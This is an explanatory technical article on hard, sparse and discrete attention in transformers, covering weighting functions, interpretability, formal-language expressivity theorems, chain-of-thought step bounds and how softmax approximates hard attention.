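# Hard and discrete attention as a way to make transformer reasoning legible and verifiable

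## What hard, sparse and discrete attention are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind ChatGPT, Claude and almost every other current language model. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its distinctive operation is attention, which lets the computation at one token use information stored at others. In a standard transformer, every earlier token contributes at least a little, so explaining why the model produced a given word means sorting through many small contributions. Hard attention uses only the token or tokens with the highest score. Sparse attention uses several tokens and gives most of the others a weight of exactly zero. Discrete attention is the umbrella term for designs that either include a token or exclude it, which covers hard attention and on/off gates. Researchers hope that transformers with these designs would be easier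 to read and easier to prove things about.

### The parts of a transformer

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors, one per position, form the residual stream, which each layer updates in two steps. First, several attention heads working in parallel bring in information from other positions. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately, using a large number of simple units called neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes heads as mainly routing and combining information, and MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts. Each head and MLP adds its output to the stream, so the final vector at each position is, apart from a rescaling step, the initial vector plus all of these outputs. The model predicts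 the next token from that sum.

A head works with three vectors per position, which it gets by multiplying the stream by three learned matrices. The query *q* is something like a search term, the key *k* like the label on a drawer, and the value *v* like the drawer's contents. Yang, Strobl and colleagues, in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, write the step for position *i* as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{i} = S(s_{i}), \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

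The score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at *i* matches the key at *j*, and *d* is the number of entries in a key. The weighting function *S* turns the row of scores into weights that sum to one. The head's output $c_i$ is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In a model that generates text, *j* runs only over positions up to *i*, because later tokens do not exist yet. Most of the variants below change only *S*.

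### From scores to weights

Take a query that faces four tokens with scores 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and suppose for simplicity that their values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. The standard weighting function is softmax, which weights each token in proportion to the exponential of its score:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The weights are about 0.51, 0.31, 0.11 and 0.07, and the head outputs 17.4, which is not the value of any of the four tokens. This is soft attention, in which every visible token gets some weight because an exponential is never zero.

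Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on the token with the highest score. The weights are (1, 0, 0, 0) and the output is exactly 10. If two tokens tie for the highest score, as in (2, 2, 1, 0), the leftmost version picks the first and outputs 10, while the rightmost version picks the second and outputs 20. Average-hard attention splits the weight equally among the tied tokens, which gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) and an output of 15.

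The tie rule changes what a network can do. If all the tokens tie, averaging their values gives the proportion of 1s in a string of bits, which is enough to tell whether it has at least as many 1s as 0s. Pérez and colleagues showed in 2019 that average-hard attention can decide this for strings of any length. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (Hao, Angluin and Frank, 2022) proved a limit on unique-hard attention which implies that it cannot. However, a head that averages over a tie no longer points at one token.

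Sparsemax lies between soft and hard. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, defined it as the set of weights closest to the raw scores, in ordinary Euclidean distance, among all sets of non-negative weights that sum to one. In practice one finds a threshold τ, subtracts it from every score and sets whatever falls below zero to zero:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(s)_j = \max(s_j - \tau,\ 0)$$

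The threshold τ must make the weights sum to one. If only the top two tokens in the first example get nonzero weight, τ is (2 + 1.5 − 1)/2 = 1.25 and the weights are (0.75, 0.25, 0, 0). Including the third token would require τ = (4 − 1)/3 = 1, but its score of 0.5 is below that threshold, so its weight is zero. When the score gap, the difference between the highest score and the next highest, is at least 1, sparsemax gives the same weights as average-hard attention.

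Softmax and sparsemax both choose the weights that maximize the weighted average of the scores plus a bonus for spreading the weight around. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) showed that they differ only in how they measure the spread. This leads to entmax, a family of weighting functions with an adjustable parameter α. Softmax is the member at α = 1 and sparsemax is the member at α = 2. The members in between also produce zeros, but less readily than sparsemax.

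Top-*k* attention is cruder. It keeps the *k* highest-scoring tokens, typically applies softmax to those and drops the rest.

| Weighting rule | Scores (2, 1.5, 0.5, 0) | Scores (2, 2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.51, 0.31, 0.11, 0.07 | 0.40, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 |
| Sparsemax | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Top-2 | 0.62, 0.38, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| Unique-hard, leftmost | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
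| Unique-hard, rightmost | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Average-hard | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |

On/off gates leave softmax in place and add a switch for every pair of tokens. In the version that Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, use, the switch $A_{ij}$ is a random draw that comes up 1 with probability $\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)$ and 0 otherwise, where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The head then outputs

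$$c_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \mathrm{softmax}(s_i)_j\, v_j$$

The surviving weights are not rescaled, so if only the first gate in the example opens, the weights are (0.51, 0, 0, 0) and the output is 5.1. If no gate opens, the head moves no information. Draye and colleagues count this as a main advantage over top-*k*, which gives every query the same number of connections, and always at least one, even when the head has nothing useful to fetch.

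Soft attention became the standard because hard attention is difficult to train with gradients. Gradient-based training adjusts each of the model's weights in the direction that reduces the error, but under hard attention a small change to a score usually has no effect on the output, because the same token still has the highest score. *SparseMAP* (2018) notes that the function that picks the maximum is piecewise constant, and so ill-suited for direct use inside a neural network.

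### Heads as lookups

The case for accepting that difficulty is that hard attention turns each head into a lookup with a short, exact description. Saying that the soft head in the example "reads the first token" summarizes its weights reasonably well but is a poor prediction of its output, 17.4. The same description is exact for the hard head. *Weights to Code* (2026), which extracts programs from small transformers, uses hard attention for this reason. Its heads only route values, with descriptions such as "copy the value from the token at offset −1", and the MLPs do all the arithmetic.

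A single lookup explains little by itself, so interpretability researchers usually look for a circuit, the subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one task. The best-known example uses two attention heads. The first records at each position which token came just before it. The second, called an induction head, finds a position where the recorded token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. A model that has seen "Mrs Dalloway" and now reads "Mrs" can therefore predict "Dalloway".

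Few circuits in ordinary models are that small. Draye and colleagues note that circuits for seemingly simple tasks may run through hundreds of interacting heads and MLPs. They illustrate the problem with a four-layer toy model trained to add two-digit numbers. With ordinary attention, the model spreads information about each digit across all positions. With a penalty on the number of connections, it still adds correctly, and a person can follow the route information takes in the attention maps. This is the hoped-for result, though a toy adder is about the easiest case one could choose.

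Even in a hard head, a token with zero weight can still influence the output, because the head compares all the scores before it chooses. If the second token in the example had scored 2.1 instead of 1.5, the output would have been 20. The attention map of a hard head shows which token the head chose, but a full account of the head also has to explain why it chose that token.

### Legible, faithful, verifiable

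An account of a model is legible if it is short and plain enough for a person to read and use to predict the model's behavior. It is faithful if it describes what the model computes, rather than only matching its outputs. A model is verifiable with respect to some property if one can prove that the property holds for every input in a defined set. A network with three neurons is enough to show that legibility, faithfulness and verifiability do not always occur together, though advocates of transparent models sometimes write as if they do.

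Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets two networks of identical shape side by side. Both take two numbers and pass them through three ReLU units, which leave positive numbers alone and turn negative ones into zero. One of the networks computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

The last two terms always add up to $x_2$, so the expression equals the larger of the two inputs. That description is legible and faithful, and the proof takes one line. The other network has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It maps (3, 2) to 3.049, (4, 9) to 9.026 and (4, 93) to 92.79, and Bollig remarks that what it computes is less clear.

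"It returns the larger input" is a legible account of this messier network and a decent predictor of its output on those three inputs. But the network computes a different function, which gives 10.85 instead of 10 for (10, 0), so the account is neither faithful nor provable.

The full list of a model's weights describes the model faithfully by definition, though almost nobody could predict anything by looking at it. If a network has only three units, we can still use the list to prove things about it. But *n* ReLU units can be on or off in up to $2^n$ combinations, and at the size of a language model, the list is useless both for reading and for checking case by case.

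We can prove things about a network without understanding how it works. Wherever the on/off pattern of the three units stays fixed, the messy network is linear, and its largest deviation from the true maximum in that region must be at a corner. Checking the corners shows that the output stays within 0.86 of the larger input for all inputs between 0 and 10, but it doesn't explain how the network arrives at its answers.

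Legible but unfaithful accounts are common in practice. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of standard interpretability methods producing plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing to explain. Researchers have also disputed for years whether attention weights explain a model's outputs at all.

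These definitions apply to computation inside the network, in the single pass through the layers that produces one token. "Reasoning" often refers instead to the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a model outputs before its answer. People can read this text, but it may not faithfully describe the computation behind the answer, and discrete attention does not settle whether it does. A chain of thought also involves many passes, each of which takes in the tokens that earlier passes produced. Barez and colleagues point out that most current methods for finding circuits explain one token at a time and have trouble with behavior that unfolds over many tokens.

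### Where and what

The basic doubt about discrete attention is that it simplifies the half of attention that was already easier to read. A head's queries and keys determine where information comes from. Its values, together with the matrix that writes them into the residual stream, determine what information moves. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, calls the first half a readable "where" and the second an opaque "what". One can plot an attention pattern, but a value is a dense list of numbers, none of which need correspond to anything a person could name. Oskin gave a conventional language model the opening "It was the best of times, it was the", and the model continued with "worst". When translated into vocabulary words, the MLPs' contributions made sense, with one unit promoting superlatives and another promoting words like "hell" and "dead". The attention heads' contributions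 were incoherent, and "worst" ranked below 44,000th among the words they promoted. This is a single prompt, and Oskin thinks the vocabulary is the wrong place to look for the meaning of a value. But making the same heads hard would not have made their values easier to translate.

This gets worse with depth. In the first layer, the value at position 7 reflects only token 7 and its place in the sequence. By the tenth layer, nine layers of attention heads have added information from other positions to the residual stream there, and nine layers of MLPs have transformed it. "Copy from position 7" then specifies exactly where a head reads, but only vaguely what it copies.

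The usual explanation for why the contents are so hard to read is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Three concepts can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, measuring the stream along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU recovers the right answer by setting the negative numbers to zero. When the first two are active together, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* describes how small trained networks can store extra concepts this way when the concepts are rarely active, though the networks then have to filter out the interference between them. In such a network, no single number in a vector stands for one concept, and a neuron may respond to several unrelated ones.

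Researchers dispute how far this describes large language models. Barez and colleagues list superposition as a hypothesis and note that neurons with several meanings can arise without it. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, but calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on the threshold for what counts as one job.

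More controlled work supports this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that researchers train to untangle superposition. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons write rather than what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One of their neurons adds the token "John" in two prompts that seem unrelated, one about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and the other about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

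If these results hold up, MLPs are less opaque than the doubt about discrete attention implies. The results help less with interpreting the values that heads move. A neuron is a natural unit because the ReLU or other activation function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream, which hard heads copy from, has no such operation, as Barez and colleagues explain, so a concept there can lie along any direction.

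## What hard attention can and cannot compute

Hard heads are easier to describe than soft ones, but a network built from hard heads can compute less. Theorists measure the loss with formal languages, which are sets of strings, such as all strings of brackets that close correctly. A transformer recognizes a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects every other string, at any length. Ordinary tasks contain these problems too. For example, following nested clauses involves matching brackets, and deciding whether "it is not untrue that it is not raining" means rain involves checking whether the number of negations is even or odd.

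### Parity and brackets

Hahn (2019) proved the first limit in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. A unique-hard transformer with a fixed number of layers and heads cannot recognize two basic languages, PARITY and 2DYCK. PARITY is the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s. 2DYCK is the set of correctly nested strings of round and square brackets, so "([])" belongs to it and "([)]" does not.

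A hard-attention head reads only one bit, but it chooses that bit by comparing the scores of all of them, so it can compute some functions that depend on every bit. For example, a single head can recognize strings that contain only 1s by giving every 0 a higher score than every 1. If the string contains a 0, the head reads a 0 and the network outputs no. PARITY's dependence on every bit therefore doesn't by itself explain why it is hard.

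A single 0 is enough to show that a string is not in the all-1s language, whereas the parity of a string depends on every bit. Hahn's proof uses this difference by constructing inputs in which all the heads attend to only a few symbols.

In the first layer, the query at a given position depends only on that position and the symbol there, so each position in a bit string has just two possible queries. For each query, we can rank all combinations of position and symbol by score. The head reads the highest-ranked combination that occurs in the input. If we fix one symbol so that the top-ranked combination occurs, the head will read that position for that query, whatever the rest of the input contains.

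Doing this for every head at every position would use up the whole input, so Hahn's proof uses settings that capture many heads at once where it can. For the remaining heads, it sets a small share of the bits at random. Each head has a list of *k* high-scoring candidates, and the chance that the random bits miss all of them shrinks exponentially as *k* grows. Each head also shares candidates with only a limited number of others. The Lovász local lemma, a standard result in probability, then guarantees that at least one setting captures every head.

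Each first-layer output now depends on a bounded number of input symbols, so we can absorb the first layer into the input and repeat the argument for the second. Once we have absorbed every layer, the network's answer depends on at most *c* of the remaining free symbols, where *c* does not grow with input length. The share of symbols we had to fix can be as small as we like, say 1%, so in a long enough string some free bit has no effect on the answer. Flipping that bit changes the parity, so the network is wrong about one of the two strings.

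For brackets, Hahn first sets the first fifth of the string to "(" and the last fifth to ")". After more symbols are fixed to control where the heads attend, the string can still be completed with either balanced or unbalanced brackets, and the network cannot distinguish most of these completions. The argument works even with only one kind of bracket.

The proof assumes almost nothing else about the network, allowing any position information and any function in place of the MLPs. Soft attention has a weaker limit. Hahn showed that, for fixed weights, changing one of *n* symbols moves the final activation by an amount that shrinks like 1/*n*, so a soft-attention model becomes less confident about parity as strings grow. Its answer can still be right at low confidence, and proving limits for soft attention as strong as those for hard attention would settle a long-open problem in complexity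 theory.

### Constant-depth circuits

Hao and colleagues unified these results by showing that every language a unique-hard transformer can recognize belongs to a class called AC⁰. This class is defined by Boolean circuits, which are wiring diagrams of AND, OR and NOT gates and are unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for. In AC⁰, each gate may take any number of inputs, and the number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the string, but the longest path from input to output must stay below a fixed limit. AC⁰ is roughly what one can work out in a fixed number of rounds, if each round can include many questions of the form "are all of these true?" or "is any of these true?"

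AC⁰ circuits can simulate hard attention because they can pick a maximum in a fixed number of rounds. They compare all pairs of scores in parallel, and then one AND gate per token checks whether its score is higher than all the others. The head copies the chosen token's value without blending it with others, so each value needs at most about log *n* bits, and lookup tables of manageable size can replace the MLPs. A fixed number of layers therefore becomes a fixed number of rounds. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that AC⁰ contains neither PARITY nor MAJORITY, the language of strings with at least as many 1s as 0s.

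Hard-attention transformers can still compute many useful things. Hao and colleagues describe a network with two layers and one head that recognizes palindromes. The first layer compares each symbol with its mirror image, and the second searches for a mismatch. Hard-attention transformers can also add two *N*-digit numbers but cannot multiply them, as Amiri, Huang and colleagues showed in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025).

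However, there are AC⁰ languages that no unique-hard transformer recognizes, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

### An exact match with temporal logic

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) studies unique-hard transformers without position embeddings, the vectors that normally encode each token's position. Each head attends only to the tokens strictly before the current one, or only to those strictly after it. These transformers recognize exactly the star-free languages, which are also the languages that linear temporal logic (LTL) can define.

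A language is star-free if we can build it from single letters with "or", "not" and "followed by", without an operator for "repeat any number of times". The language (ab)+, which contains ab, abab, ababab and so on, is star-free because we can define it by exclusion, as the nonempty strings that do not start with b, do not end with a, and contain neither aa nor bb.

An LTL formula is true or false at each position in a string. The basic formula $Q_a$ is true wherever the letter is a. We can combine formulas with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and the operator *since*. The formula φ *since* ψ is true at a position if ψ was true at some earlier position and φ has been true at every position in between. A mirror-image operator, *until*, looks ahead, but recognizing a language never requires it. A string belongs to the formula's language if the formula is true at the string's last position.

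Writing ⊤ for "true" and ⊥ for "false", ⊤ *since* $Q_a$ means that an a occurred earlier. ⊥ *since* $Q_a$ means that the previous letter is an a, because ⊥ is never true and so leaves no room for positions in between. This is enough to define (ab)+:

$$P = \bot \text{ since } Q_a$$
$$E = (Q_a \wedge P) \vee (Q_b \wedge \neg P)$$
$$Y = Q_b \wedge \neg E \wedge \neg(\top \text{ since } E)$$

*E* marks an error, which is either an a right after another a or a b without an a before it. *Y* accepts the string if it ends in b and contains no error.

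Boolean RASP expresses the same thing as a program. It is the smallest member of the RASP family, and each of its variables is a row of 0s and 1s with one entry per position:

$$P(i) := \blacktriangleright_j [\,j<i,\ 1\,]\ \ Q_a(j) : 0$$
$$E(i) := (Q_a(i) \wedge P(i)) \vee (Q_b(i) \wedge \neg P(i))$$
$$F(i) := \blacktriangleright_j [\,j<i,\ E(j)\,]\ \ 1 : 0$$
$$Y(i) := Q_b(i) \wedge \neg E(i) \wedge \neg F(i)$$

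The triangle stands for a hard attention head that breaks ties to the right. The brackets specify which positions the head can attend to and which of those qualify. The head attends to the rightmost qualifying position and returns the value written after the brackets, or the default after the colon if no position qualifies. The rows for the string abbab are as follows.

| Variable | a | b | b | a | b |
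|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P*: the previous letter is a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *E*: error here | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *F*: error earlier | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *Y*: accept if the string ends here | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last entry of *Y* is 0, so the program rejects the string. In the corresponding transformer, attention heads compute *P* and *F*, and MLPs compute *E* and *Y*. The network has two layers because *F* depends on *E*, which depends on *P*.

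The logic and the architecture match because *since* works the same way as a rightmost-hard attention head. To evaluate φ *since* ψ, the head attends to the most recent position where ψ is true or φ is false, and the formula holds if ψ is true there.

Yang and colleagues also proved the converse, that any transformer of this design can be translated back into a Boolean RASP program. Without position embeddings, its vectors can take only finitely many values however long the input is, so a fixed set of true-or-false variables can describe them all. Every such transformer therefore has a faithful description in a simple language, which is encouraging for legibility. But the description may be long, because one step in the translation to LTL can make the program exponentially larger.

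Hard attention cannot recognize the language (aa)*, which contains the strings of a's with even length. On a string of only a's, the truth value of any LTL formula is eventually constant across positions. This is clear for $Q_a$, and "and", "or" and "not" preserve it. For φ *since* ψ, consider the positions after φ and ψ have both become constant. If ψ is true there, the whole formula becomes true and stays true. If ψ is false there, the formula either keeps its last value or becomes false and stays false. The truth value of "the length so far is even" changes at every position, so no LTL formula expresses it.

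Hahn's theorem rules out bracket matching only when nesting is unlimited. For nesting up to depth two, Yang and colleagues give a short program that marks every pair that closes immediately, ignores those pairs, and checks that the remaining brackets match. The same method works for any fixed depth and any number of bracket types. Given the success of transformers on real text, Hahn suggested that models too weak for unlimited nesting can still approximate natural language well.

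Yang and colleagues showed that adding a layer always lets a hard-attention transformer recognize some languages it could not recognize before. The number of layers a language requires equals the number of *since* operators that its formula must nest.

### Ties, windows and positions

The program for (ab)+ depends on the direction in which its heads break ties. A rightmost head can read the previous token by giving all earlier tokens the same score, because it then picks the last of them. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) showed in *Unique Hard Attention* that leftmost heads without position information cannot do this. Suppose a leftmost head at position 4 reads position 3. At position 5 the head should read position 4, but position 3 still qualifies and is further left, so the head reads position 3 again. (This assumes that whether a token qualifies does not depend on where the head is,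 but one can rewrite any Boolean RASP program so that this holds.) Rightmost heads can imitate leftmost ones in two steps, by first marking every position that has a qualifying token before it and then reading the one qualifying token without a mark.

Leftmost attention therefore corresponds to a weaker logic, which can express "at some earlier position" but not *since*. It cannot recognize (ab)+. Soft attention and average-hard attention have the same power as leftmost attention if the network uses fixed precision (a constant number of bits per value) and no position information. In that setting, rightmost-hard attention is stronger than soft attention. Jerad and colleagues think this may explain why transformers have trouble retrieving the most recent of several stored values, a task on which Liu and colleagues found them unreliable in 2023.

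A designer can also supply the missing ability directly with local attention, which restricts a head to a window of recent tokens and is usually used to save computation. Li and Cotterell (2026), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, proved that local attention adds an operator for "at the previous position" to the logic of fixed-precision soft attention. A network that combines local and ordinary heads can do strictly more than a network with either kind alone, including recognizing (ab)+, but it cannot recognize brackets nested two deep. A window of one token adds the most expressive power. Softmax has to give that single token a weight of 1, so the head's attention is hard without any special training.

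Position embeddings also let transformers recognize more languages. With an embedding that alternates between 1 and −1, a transformer can tell from the last position whether the length is even, so it can recognize (aa)*. More generally, Yang and colleagues showed that with embeddings made of sine waves with rational frequencies, their transformers recognize exactly the regular languages in AC⁰. (A regular language is one that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize.) PARITY is regular but lies outside AC⁰, and Hahn's proof shows that no position embedding makes it recognizable.

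### Averaging and counting

Average-hard attention can recognize languages outside AC⁰ because averaging over tied positions lets it compare counts. Hao and colleagues' examples include MAJORITY and the language of correctly nested strings with one type of bracket and no limit on depth.

The counterpart of Boolean RASP for counting is C-RASP, whose programs count the positions that satisfy a condition and compare the totals. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) credits Yang and Chiang with using it in 2024 to analyze how soft attention counts. MAJORITY takes three lines:

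$$A(i) := \#_{j \le i}\ Q_1(j)$$
$$B(i) := \#_{j \le i}\ Q_0(j)$$
$$Y(i) := A(i) \ge B(i)$$

For brackets, the program checks that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. These programs are about as legible as the Boolean ones, even though the corresponding heads attend to the whole input.

Average-hard attention's advantage over leftmost attention depends on numerical precision. To tell 500 ones in 1,000 bits from 501, a network must distinguish 0.500 from 0.501, but the common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds both to 0.5. Longer strings need finer distinctions, so the bits of precision must grow roughly as the logarithm of the string's length. At fixed precision, the advantage disappears, as Jerad and colleagues noted. With logarithmic precision, average-hard and soft attention both stay within TC⁰, which is AC⁰ plus gates that take a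 majority vote.

| Language | Can unique-hard attention with a fixed number of layers recognize it? |
|---|---|
| Strings of 1s only | Yes |
| (ab)+ | Yes, if ties go to the right or the network has position information |
| Brackets nested to a fixed depth | Yes, on the same condition |
| (aa)*, palindromes | Only with position information |
| MAJORITY, one type of bracket at any depth | No, but average-hard attention can if precision grows |
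| PARITY | No, whatever the position information |

### Writing down intermediate steps

All of these limits apply to a single pass through the network. A model that writes a chain of thought can get past them because it can read its earlier results. For PARITY, it can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. For the input 1011 it writes 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means odd. At each step, one head copies the last result and another fetches the next bit.

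Amiri and colleagues proved that with unique-hard attention, the number of steps needed to compute PARITY must grow in proportion to the length of the input. Like Hahn, they start by fixing a few input symbols so that every value in the network depends on at most *c* of the rest. With *H* heads in each of *L* layers, fixing at most another *cHL* symbols per written token makes the whole chain independent of the remaining input. If the chain is much shorter than the input, the answer is then determined while most of the input is still free, which is impossible for PARITY.

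The same argument covers other tasks. Multiplying two *N*-digit binary numbers takes at least on the order of *N* steps. The school method takes about *N*², but Amiri and colleagues found a chain of about *N* log *N* steps that uses the Fourier transform. Finding the median of *N* numbers takes a number of steps proportional to *N*, and finding a path through a network takes a number proportional to the length of the network's description. For regular languages, the model needs either no written steps or a number proportional to the input's length.

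In *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) found exactly how many chain-of-thought steps a single-layer network needs for two tasks. It needs *t* steps to follow a chain of *t* references, where each entry in a list gives the position of the next entry to read, and *k* steps to find the *k*-th 1 in a bit string. Extra heads do not reduce either number on long inputs.

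With enough steps, a transformer can carry out any computation. The standard proof simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time as it moves along a tape. The transformer has no tape, so it writes a log of the machine's actions instead. Kolaitis and Sengupta break each step into three parts: add up the past movements to find where the machine is now, find the last time it was there, and read the symbol it wrote then. If the number of steps may grow polynomially with the input's length, a transformer with average-hard attention and logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

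In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) gave a version of this proof that suits discrete attention especially well. Every entry in the residual stream is −1, 0 or 1. When several tokens tie for the highest score, they all carry the same value, so a head gives the same result whichever one it picks. These properties require the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Brösamle and Eckstein first built the networks with hard attention, then converted them to softmax.

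### Can a person read the steps?

In Brösamle and Eckstein's construction, each token in the main log records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. At regular intervals, the network also records the machine's position on the tape. Anyone with the machine's rule table can check a token by looking up two earlier ones, the one with the last state and the one with the last symbol written at the current position. This makes the log about as legible as a computation can be. The log is also faithful, because the next step depends on what it contains.

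A trained model need not write so plainly, though Amiri and colleagues prove that some of the work has to appear in the tokens. If a unique-hard model writes only dots before its answer, it cannot compute PARITY unless the number of dots grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. But the theorem only requires the tokens to carry information, so a model could encode its running parity as a choice between "so" and "thus", and a person would see only filler. Any task that fits within a single pass, such as adding two numbers, also need not leave a trace in the text.

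Even faithful logs can be too long for a person to read. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a model to solve Sudokus by writing out a search, with regular summaries of its progress. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in their test set, which take between one and nine million tokens each. At 250 tokens a minute, a person would need 600 hours to read nine million. Every line would be legible, but in practice only another program could check the whole log.

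### Finite inputs and trained networks

The impossibility theorems concern strings of unlimited length, while real models have a maximum input length. Each time Hahn's proof removes a layer, the number of inputs on which a value can depend grows from *c* to $c(2^c kH + 1)$. Even if *k* and *H* were 1, which is too small for the proof to work, this number would grow over three layers from 1 to 3, then 27, then about 3.6 billion. By itself, the proof therefore rules out nothing for a three-layer network that reads a million tokens. Sharper arguments may give better bounds, but the theorems do not settle whether a model with a known maximum length can recognize PARITY.

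Adding layers is one way around the theorem. Brösamle and Eckstein showed that hard attention can recognize any regular language up to a chosen length if the number of layers grows with the logarithm of that length. For PARITY, the network can combine bits into pairs, pairs into fours and so on, so 1,024 bits take ten rounds.

Some soft-attention weights compute PARITY, but training doesn't reliably find them, and transformers trained on the task consistently fail on long strings. Amiri and colleagues explain this with a result by Hahn and Rofin (2024). When flipping almost any input bit changes the answer, the weights that solve the task stop working if they change slightly, and gradient descent rarely settles on them. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments, small transformers generalized on binary multiplication only when they wrote out intermediate steps. On PARITY, the models still succeeded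 when they wrote down only every third intermediate result, but not when they wrote many fewer.

Theory sometimes predicts the outcome of training very well. Li and Cotterell trained soft-attention models on eight formal languages with strings of up to 40 letters and tested them on strings of up to 500. Without position encodings, the models that combined ordinary heads with local heads, which have one-token windows, were perfect on the six languages they can recognize in theory and on neither of the other two. With standard position encodings, the results fit the theory less clearly. Position information can in principle make up for missing local heads, but in these experiments it did not, and it often made the results worse. Local heads also improved a small language model's predictions of Wikipedia text, although Li and Cotterell caution that the results could differ at larger scale.

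## How closely ordinary attention imitates hard attention

Results about hard attention would carry over to existing language models if softmax already put nearly all of its weight on one token. Researchers could then treat ordinary heads as lookups and would not need to train a discrete model, which is difficult. How much weight the top token gets depends mostly on the gap between its score and the other tokens' scores, and on how many tokens the head can attend to.

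### The gap and the length

Suppose one token has the highest score and the other *n* − 1 tokens all score *g* lower. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so we can set the top score to 0 and the others to −*g*. The top token's exponential is then 1, each of the others is $e^{-g}$, and the top token's weight is

$$\alpha_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,e^{-g}}$$

If the top token scores 5 higher than every other token, each of the others gets less than 1% of its weight. The top token gets 0.94 of the total weight when there are 10 tokens, but only 0.13 when there are 1,000, because the other 999 together have almost seven times its weight.

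| Score gap | 10 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| 15 | >0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.97 |

To keep the top token's weight at 0.99, the gap must be about 6.8 for 10 tokens, 11.5 for 1,000 and 18.4 for a million. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the other tokens tie. If most of them score far below the runner-up, the top token keeps more of the weight. The required gap grows only with the logarithm of the length, but nothing in ordinary softmax makes the actual gap grow.

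### One changed symbol

The same dilution explains Hahn's lemma that swapping any one symbol except the last changes a soft-attention model's output by at most a constant divided by *n*. The lemma assumes that the parameters do not depend on *n* and that the position embeddings are bounded. It also assumes that the operations at each position, such as MLPs, are Lipschitz continuous, meaning they magnify a change in their input by at most a fixed factor.

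Under these assumptions, all scores stay within a fixed range, so no token's weight can exceed some constant divided by *n*. Swapping a symbol may greatly change the vector at its own position, but heads at other positions give that vector a tiny weight, so their outputs change by an amount of order 1/*n*. The MLPs magnify this change by at most a fixed factor. The next layer's heads then give a tiny weight to the one vector that has changed a lot, and the other vectors have changed very little, so the total change is again of order 1/*n*. Each layer makes the constant larger, but the number of layers is fixed, so the change remains of order 1/*n*.

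In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang and colleagues point out that such small changes make soft components difficult to chain together. If one component's "yes" and "no" differ by only 1/*n*, a later component that expects 0 or 1 cannot use them. Chiang and Cholak's 2022 soft-attention network for PARITY has this weakness, since its outputs for even and odd strings move closer together as the strings get longer.

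The lemma no longer applies if any of its assumptions is dropped. For example, layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, is not Lipschitz continuous in its original form, because it divides by the standard deviation of the vector's entries. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes how to exploit this. An MLP clips every entry to plus or minus some small number, and the normalization then enlarges them all to plus or minus 1. But practical implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the operation Lipschitz continuous again.

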